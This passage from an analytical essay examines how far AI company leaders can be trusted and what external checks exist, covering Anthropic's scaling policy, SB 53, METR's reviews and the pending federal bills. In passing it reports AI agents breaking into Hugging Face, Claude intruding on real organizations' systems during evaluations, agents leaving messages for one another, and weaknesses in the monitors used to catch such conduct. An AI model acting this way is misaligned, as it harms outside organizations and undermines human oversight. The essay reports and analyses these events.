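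Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company, and said it would not enforce them. Both companies corrected the practice only after or around the time outsiders began asking about it. The corrections are weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have made them too.

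### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was a case of tying hands. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level.

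The company has since published eight more versions. The most important change came with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, in force since July, was still current on 2 December 2026.

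Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reason. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This argument is serious because a promise to stop regardless of what others do could make the world more dangerous. A sincere leader might well conclude that the original promise was a mistake.

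However, Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors. The company also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise when keeping it was starting to look like a disadvantage. A self-interested company would do that, but so would a sincere one that had only then understood the problem. The main consequence for Anthropic was criticism. Its investors evidently didn't punish it, since it completed a record stock market listing nine months later.

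Parts of the old policy remain. Anthropic says it will keep protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as the existing ones. It also makes promises that take effect only if it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. It must publish risk reports, and it publicly grades itself on safety goals, although these "are not hard commitments".

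Anthropic has met at least one of its goals early. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October. That counts in Anthropic's favour, since it had expressed only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting the goal didn't require it to hold back a product.

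### Scores on the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release, protect them from theft and report the models' capabilities. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

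The method measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, though it may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Many of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the best ones of mid-2023, so a company without such a model could score badly without breaking any of them. The scores are better evidence that, two years after making the commitments to win public confidence, many of the companies had given the public little means of checking whether they had kept them.

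OpenAI's first place also shows why a high score is weak evidence of sincerity. Publishing a report on a new model is fairly cheap, and big companies with many customers have commercial reasons to do it. By then, OpenAI had reportedly failed to deliver on its much more expensive computing pledge. No later study seems to have repeated the scoring with the same method. The Future of Life Institute has kept grading AI companies on safety, but it uses its own standards, so its grades can't show whether the companies got better at keeping these promises.

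### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which would restrict defence contractors' use of its products. The day before the deadline, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

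The government carried out the threat. The contract was small, equal to about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The label was much more dangerous, because contractors and cautious customers might stop using Claude altogether. WIRED reported in March that Anthropic thought the dispute could cost it billions.

The legal dispute was still going on in late 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a federal court in California had found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web.

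The refusal can be read as self-interested. Many of Anthropic's staff care about these issues and could easily find work elsewhere. The dispute also won the company admirers, and its app reached the top of Apple's download chart within days. A company also has commercial reasons not to supply an autonomous weapon that might kill the wrong people.

But anyone who holds this reading has to explain why a leader who cared only for profit would accept a known and possibly enormous penalty in exchange for uncertain publicity. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the deadline, and Altman said the contract reflected similar principles on surveillance and weapons. If he was right, a more flexible negotiator could have kept the business and most of the credit. Anthropic evidently thought the wording mattered enough to risk the penalty.

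The refusal concerned only what a customer may do with Claude, though. Amodei didn't object to military work in general, and Anthropic had sought it. A leader who refuses to help with surveillance despite serious consequences could still release a risky model because a competitor is about to release one.

### The delay to Anthropic's next model

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a larger and more capable group might do. Most of what he proposed depended on other companies and governments. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

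A call for everyone to slow down is little evidence of sincerity, because the speaker gives up nothing unless the others agree. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised this objection at once, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. One answer is that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by early December. Amodei added that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without the government's support.

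Anthropic did slow down on its own, at least a little. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) and paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

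The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this estimate was slightly too low. The number is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, which preserves much of the progress that would have gone into the model.

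This estimate measures the benefit to the world, but a signal's value depends on how much the sender gives up. A company could burn $10 billion in cash and make nobody safer, yet show that it cared about something other than money. The delay's cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. The company's revenue averaged about $850 million a week in the first nine months of 2026. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, six weeks without it would cost about $500 million. That is a large sum, but well under 2% of a year's sales. Falling behind a rival could cost far more.

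The shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). That rise added roughly $1.8 billion to the paper value of each co-founder's stake. The shares had been volatile, and Amodei couldn't have known how they would move. But if stockholders thought the delay was good for business, a leader who cared only about profit might have chosen it too. Theft of its model weights would be a commercial disaster for Anthropic, so any sensible owner would accept a delay to improve security.

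Another problem is what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls fakeability, or how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. Outsiders can't see when a training run would otherwise have begun, so a company short of chips could describe an unavoidable wait as a sacrifice. Nothing suggests that Anthropic invented the delay, and the outside evaluators may be able to confirm what happened.

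Anthropic's other new promise, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The table gives estimates of what such a wait would achieve if companies kept doing it. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
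|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research continues during the waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is about a tenth of one year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic's offer to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and slowing to 85.

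Critics like Häggström may be right that Anthropic is doing far too little, but its leaders can still be sincere in making a small sacrifice. Amodei thinks stopping would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and someone who believes that will accept only modest delays, however much he cares about safety. The delay is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some speed for safety, but poor evidence that they would give up their lead.

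### The charge of regulatory capture

Along with the delay, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they benefit it.

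The charge is plausible on its face. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was arguably in the lead. A leader gains if the law makes everyone slow down at once. Compliance costs also burden small competitors more. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they take about 0.1% of revenue from a company with $40 billion and 25% from one with $200 million.

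But the waiting period would hurt the companies with the strongest models most, because they gain most from using those models in their own research. A small company that is two years behind could continue much as before. The plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. A company that only wanted protection from competitors could ask for expensive paperwork requirements without proposing to give the government that power.

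Sacks had stronger grounds for criticism in October, when the press published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. By November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that a federal law shouldn't weaken companies' liability. Either he had changed his mind or public criticism had changed Anthropic's position. Sacks also has his own policy to defend. In September he told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). If safety is up to developers, as he argued, it matters even more whether their leaders can be relied on when safety is expensive.

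Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but also that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This position avoids a dispute about motives, because a good rule remains good even if its sponsor benefits from it, and legislators can judge the text without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

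### Two lists of Anthropic's choices

In October the safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine examples of conduct that he thought contradicted Anthropic's image. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices he said the company had made. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both lists.

Calvin's list included the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy, $500 billion in deals for computing power, and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei's list included support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, strict bioweapons filters that also block some legitimate users, the delayed release of the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei admitted that Anthropic should have handled some of the episodes better, including the letter and the leaked bill.

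Each man chose the examples that suited him, so counting them tells us little. Several items on Calvin's list, such as buying chips, didn't break any promise Anthropic had made. Several on Amodei's also have an ordinary business explanation, as he acknowledged. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a lot, but thought that in several cases circumstances had forced it to act, in ways the public couldn't always see. The biological filters are perhaps the strongest example on Amodei's list, because they annoy paying customers every day and the people they protect will never know it.

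### The co-founders' pledges

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Amodei announced in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. At the offering price, that would be about $16 billion each. Someone who wanted only to be rich wouldn't give away that much, but most of the giving hasn't happened yet. A general pledge that names no recipient or date is also nearly impossible to enforce. Until the founders give the money away, outsiders have only a statement that the founders would be embarrassed to break.

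Keeping the pledge wouldn't remove the founders' financial interest in Anthropic's success. With 240 million shares, a founder would still keep $48 million of the gain from every $1 rise in the share price. He may also care about the other $192 million, because it pays for causes he believes in. A generous founder can therefore want a high share price as much as a greedy one does, and may find it easier to justify taking a risk to raise it.

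The pledge also leaves the founders in control of the general vote, so a leader who mainly wanted influence could keep the pledge without giving up that control.

### Altman's financial interests

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee, "I have no equity in OpenAI." He held no shares directly, though OpenAI disclosed on its website that he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. He still received no stake in the October 2025 restructuring. At a valuation of $500 billion, a 1% stake would have been worth $5 billion, so if he could have had one and turned it down, he gave up a lot of money.

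However, he had other ways to gain from OpenAI's growth. The 2026 trial put his stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI on the public record, and the press had already reported several of them:

- Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he invested $375 million in 2021, later discussed selling electricity to OpenAI.
- Reddit, of which he and entities linked to him held nearly 9% before its 2024 listing, licensed its content to OpenAI that May.
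- Rain, a chip start-up he had backed, got a non-binding agreement in 2019 under which OpenAI would spend $51 million on its chips.
- Cerebras, another chipmaker he had invested in early, agreed in January 2026 to supply OpenAI with computing power worth more than $10 billion.

In some ways such stakes are a worse conflict of interest than equity in OpenAI would be. Suppose an executive owns 30% of a supplier, and OpenAI pays that supplier $100 million more than the market price. His share of the gain is $30 million. If he also owned 7% of OpenAI, his share of its loss would be $7 million, but without equity he loses nothing. Having no equity removes his incentive to put OpenAI's profits ahead of its mission, but he can still benefit from its spending.

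OpenAI says that other people make these decisions. It said that its chief operating officer led the Reddit deal and its independent directors approved it. Altman reportedly stepped aside from the talks with Helion. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said in 2024 that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his investments. Stepping aside is the normal remedy and often a good one, but the employees who negotiate in his place still know that he has invested in the supplier and decides their promotions. None of this shows that OpenAI overpaid anyone, but telling senators that he had "no equity" gave them an incomplete picture of what he stood to gain.

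### Testimony about Altman's candour

A leader's private interests matter less if the people overseeing him can believe what he tells them. Several people who worked closely with Altman said they couldn't believe him. In a memo written for OpenAI's board before it dismissed Altman in 2023, Sutskever accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed the memo in sworn testimony in October 2025. Tasha McCauley also testified that the board had doubts about Altman's honesty.

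Helen Toner gave concrete examples in a May 2024 interview. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. OpenAI said his ownership was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Toner also said Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her after CSET published its paper on costly signals. The paper, which she co-wrote, compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

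Altman has denied deceiving the board. Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Sutskever conceded that much of his memo's evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of its claims with the people involved. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the dispute, and Musk's side called witnesses to help it win.

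These replies weaken each accusation, but the accusations taken together are harder to dismiss because the accusers had different jobs and interests. Sutskever held a stake worth billions in the company he was criticizing, and gained nothing obvious by testifying that its chief executive had been dishonest. Taylor and Summers can speak only for the period after the dismissal, when Altman knew that directors and lawyers were watching him closely. The jury never decided whether Altman had been dishonest. On the public evidence, he probably misled colleagues at times before November 2023, but outsiders can't tell how often or how seriously.

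That is a problem for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which depends on information from the company he runs.

### Why good character does not bind a successor

Even if much better evidence convinced everyone that Amodei or Altman would always put humanity first, that would justify trusting him only while he held his job. If a chief executive has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that he is still there after ten years is about 35%. His successor would have the same authority over the models, the staff and the money, but might not share his commitment to humanity.

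The two men who led the work that OpenAI's computing pledge was meant to support had both left within eleven months of the announcement, when the pledge still had more than three years to run. Nobody who stayed had the same personal stake in keeping it.

Karpf argued that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. That conclusion doesn't depend on doubting his sincerity. The more dangerous the technology, the less sensible it is for the outcome to depend on who runs a company. A sincere leader has reason to agree, and can act on that by making commitments that last after he leaves. For example, no later chief executive can take back $16 billion that a founder gives to independent charities, whereas the six-week delay doesn't oblige Amodei's successor to delay anything.

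## Checks from outside the company: audits, laws and protection for employees who speak up

Commitments that outlast a leader can also come from outside the company. By December 2026, California could fine AI developers for breaking their published safety rules or misleading people about them, and Anthropic had let outside evaluators work in its offices. Both arrangements fix weaknesses of voluntary promises, but outsiders still depend heavily on what the companies write down and hand over.

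### Whether officials need to trust a company at all

If an outside authority can inspect an AI developer and stop it from acting dangerously, officials have much less reason to care who elects its directors. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, took this view in November 2026, when she and two colleagues outlined a federal safety bill. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and she wanted a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

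The history of nuclear regulation in the United States supports the idea that inspectors need legal access and no stake in the industry's growth. Until Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, the agency that inspected reactors also had the job of promoting nuclear power. The change came eight years after a partial meltdown near Detroit, which conflicts with the account in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow. It compares AI with nuclear power and says the United States built an independent regulator without waiting for a meltdown.

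Inspectors can measure radiation at a reactor, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no comparable instrument for AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on a safety test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Companies also rarely state their safety claims in a form that outsiders could prove false. Outside checkers therefore need access to the company's logs, unpublished results and staff to make sense of a model.

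Unless a regulator can act on the findings, the company's own board or the people who choose it must do so. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is at least $500 million (IAPP, *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on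 the map*).

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that before the law, developers published safety information about their models voluntarily and inconsistently. A company that quietly skipped a safeguard it had announced had mostly just broken a promise. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the company betrayed its mission or that anyone was hurt.

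SB 53 doesn't specify what a company must promise, though. Each company writes its own framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version with a justification. The law wouldn't stop a company from withdrawing a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Lawmakers also softened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier version required annual independent audits, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, but the final law only requires developers to disclose the role of any outside evaluators they used. The good-faith exemption is sensible, because companies that feared a fine for every honest mistake would publish as little as they could. The lower penalty is harder to defend, because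 $1 million is about twelve minutes of sales at Anthropic's average revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A single fine that small would hardly worry a large developer, so most of the deterrence has to come from bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits.

The amendments also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in may not have qualified on that ground. The messages that agents left for one another in May almost certainly didn't qualify, even though a regulator would most want to hear about early warnings like that.

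### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was its first to reach the "high" category of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

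OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

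OpenAI may well have described its original intention accurately, but it announced its interpretation of the rule alongside the release that the rule was supposed to govern. If a company can resolve ambiguities in its rules in its own favour when they become inconvenient, the rules restrain it very little. SB 53 may even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because precise ones are easier to break. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, essentially that a company choose a plan and be honest about it.

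California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint appears to have led to no penalty or public ruling as of early December 2026. Members of the public can complain under SB 53, but they have no way to find out why the state hasn't acted or to make it act.

### Employees who report a danger

An attorney general can't act on a breach that nobody reports, and staff are usually the first to know. OpenAI's old exit agreements showed how a company could keep them quiet. SB 53 forbids developers from using contracts or threats to stop certain employees from telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and can recover legal fees if they win.

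Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, though a director accused in a report need not receive it. The requirement makes boards somewhat less dependent on chief executives for information, and directors can't easily say they didn't know about a warning that the law required someone to pass on. At OpenAI it should also help the Safety and Security Committee, because the committee's chair is entitled to whatever safety information the company's directors receive.

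The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who comes across a problem has to rely on more general whistleblower law. The amendments also removed contractors, which matters because companies outsource some of their most dangerous testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude got into real organizations' systems, all during evaluations built by the same outside partner. Someone at that partner who spotted the faulty setup would not have been an Anthropic employee.

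SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and the bill text before the California Legislature exempted employees' reports from public records requests. This secrecy protects employees who speak up, but the public has to trust officials to act on the reports. The law firm DLA Piper's note *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the contents of a draft federal bill from June 2026.

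Whistleblower protection also doesn't help if staff don't recognize the danger. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders saw suspicious activity but didn't know of anything to blow the whistle about, and they advised that the tests could go on.

### What a letter from staff can force

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day and included senior executives.

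In November 2023 a smaller number of employees had got a board to reverse its decision within days. But they were nearly the whole staff of one company, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the board could grant their demand at once. The people who signed in 2026 were a small minority spread over many companies, and they didn't threaten to do anything if they were refused. Some of them ran those companies, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so at Anthropic this wasn't really staff putting pressure on management.

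Threatening to resign would also be a poor way to press this demand. A safety researcher who quits may leave the work to someone less worried, and a company that loses many staff falls behind rivals that carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its headline. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but fears being the only one to do it. Staff can apparently force a company to do something that keeps it strong, such as taking back a popular chief executive, but nobody has yet shown that they can force one to accept a serious disadvantage.

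The letter had some effect in Washington. Rep. Whitesides's office described his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to it. The bill would let federal evaluators request companies' internal measurements of how far AI is speeding up their research, which only insiders have now. OpenAI committed to very little in its own response, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on tools for doing so.

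### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company can follow its framework faithfully and still be wrong about how dangerous its models are. SB 53 does not address this weakness, but outside review does. The best-documented reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Its work with Anthropic shows how much a reviewer's conclusions depend on access.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models probably didn't have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it had failed to notice was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic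 harm from many of the remaining problems.

METR staff published their assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

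Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low becomes weaker as models become more capable.

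The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since details of what its monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them. But without the examples, a careful reader of the public report would have trusted one layer of the argument too much and could not have discovered the mistake.

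METR had already found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in May. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found that the company's February risk report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

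METR had far better access for a third review, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. It concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

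The public could read all of October's review, which was thin, but only the conclusions of November's much deeper one. The November review is probably more useful, provided people trust METR, which raises O'Neill's problem of who checks the auditors. A second reviewer with the same access could help, because readers could at least see whether two teams that had examined the secret evidence agreed.

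### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

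A reviewer inside the company's offices can ask for documents that aren't in any report, which reduces the company's power to choose the evidence. Even preparing for outside review seems to help. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into real systems and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it came across a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is good evidence for outside review, because preparing for it revealed the missed case without METR having to find anything.

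*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the arrangement began, argues that METR is not, because it isn't really independent, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed connections that might require an accountant to turn down an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

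The third objection seems the most serious. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can expel its evaluators. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical report or walking out, and expelling METR would do real damage to Anthropic's reputation. The risk to its reputation is a useful restraint in ordinary times, but it would be weakest in a crisis, if Anthropic's leaders decided that secrecy or speed mattered more. On independence, the people who understand these models well enough to evaluate them mostly come from a small community, so excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would leave few good candidates.

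### Promises written as contracts

A company that puts its promise in a contract gives the other party a clear right to sue, which an audit doesn't do. Elon Musk had no written agreement with OpenAI when he gave it money, and he spent much of his lawsuit arguing about what anyone had promised.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a contract for profits in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would agree in advance to give away part of any extremely large future profits for the benefit of humanity. It would owe nothing in normal times, and the rate would rise with profits as a share of the world economy, like income tax brackets. As an illustration, take world output of $120 trillion a year and charge 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of it, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. A company earning $3 trillion would owe

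1% × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 20% × ($3 trillion − $1.2 trillion) ≈ $371 billion.

| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12.4% |
| $15 trillion | $3.67 trillion | 24.5% |

A company has the least reason to resist signing when such profits look unlikely. Outsiders would therefore learn little about its motives from its signature, since even a selfish founder might promise an unlikely payment to gain goodwill today. But the clause would also bind the founder's successors, who might have to pay.

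The company could try to avoid paying by moving profits to an affiliate or reinvesting everything, so that it never reports a windfall. Enforcing the clause also requires a counterparty that still exists decades later and is willing to sue an enormously powerful company. The clause covers only money, so a company could pay everything it owed and still release a dangerous model.

No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the nearest equivalent, and the 2025 restructuring removed it. Anthropic's public benefit fund holds shares that the company still controls, so nobody outside the company has a comparable right to the money.

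Contracts could also make evaluators more secure. For example, Anthropic could promise METR access for five years and agree to pay a large sum to charity if it ended that access early. This would answer part of Gyges's third objection without a new law.

### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, and none had passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who would verify companies' claims, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

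| Bill | Who would check the company | Standard for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal standards |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards meeting the objections to METR's role, because a company couldn't withdraw access that the law required. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally. But the government would need many more skilled evaluators, and would itself have to be trustworthy. The administration that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk would gain staff inside the company and the power to block its models. Independent verifiers reduce that danger, but they may hesitate to fail a company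 that chooses and pays them. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would presumably also spend much of their time checking whether companies follow rules the companies wrote themselves.

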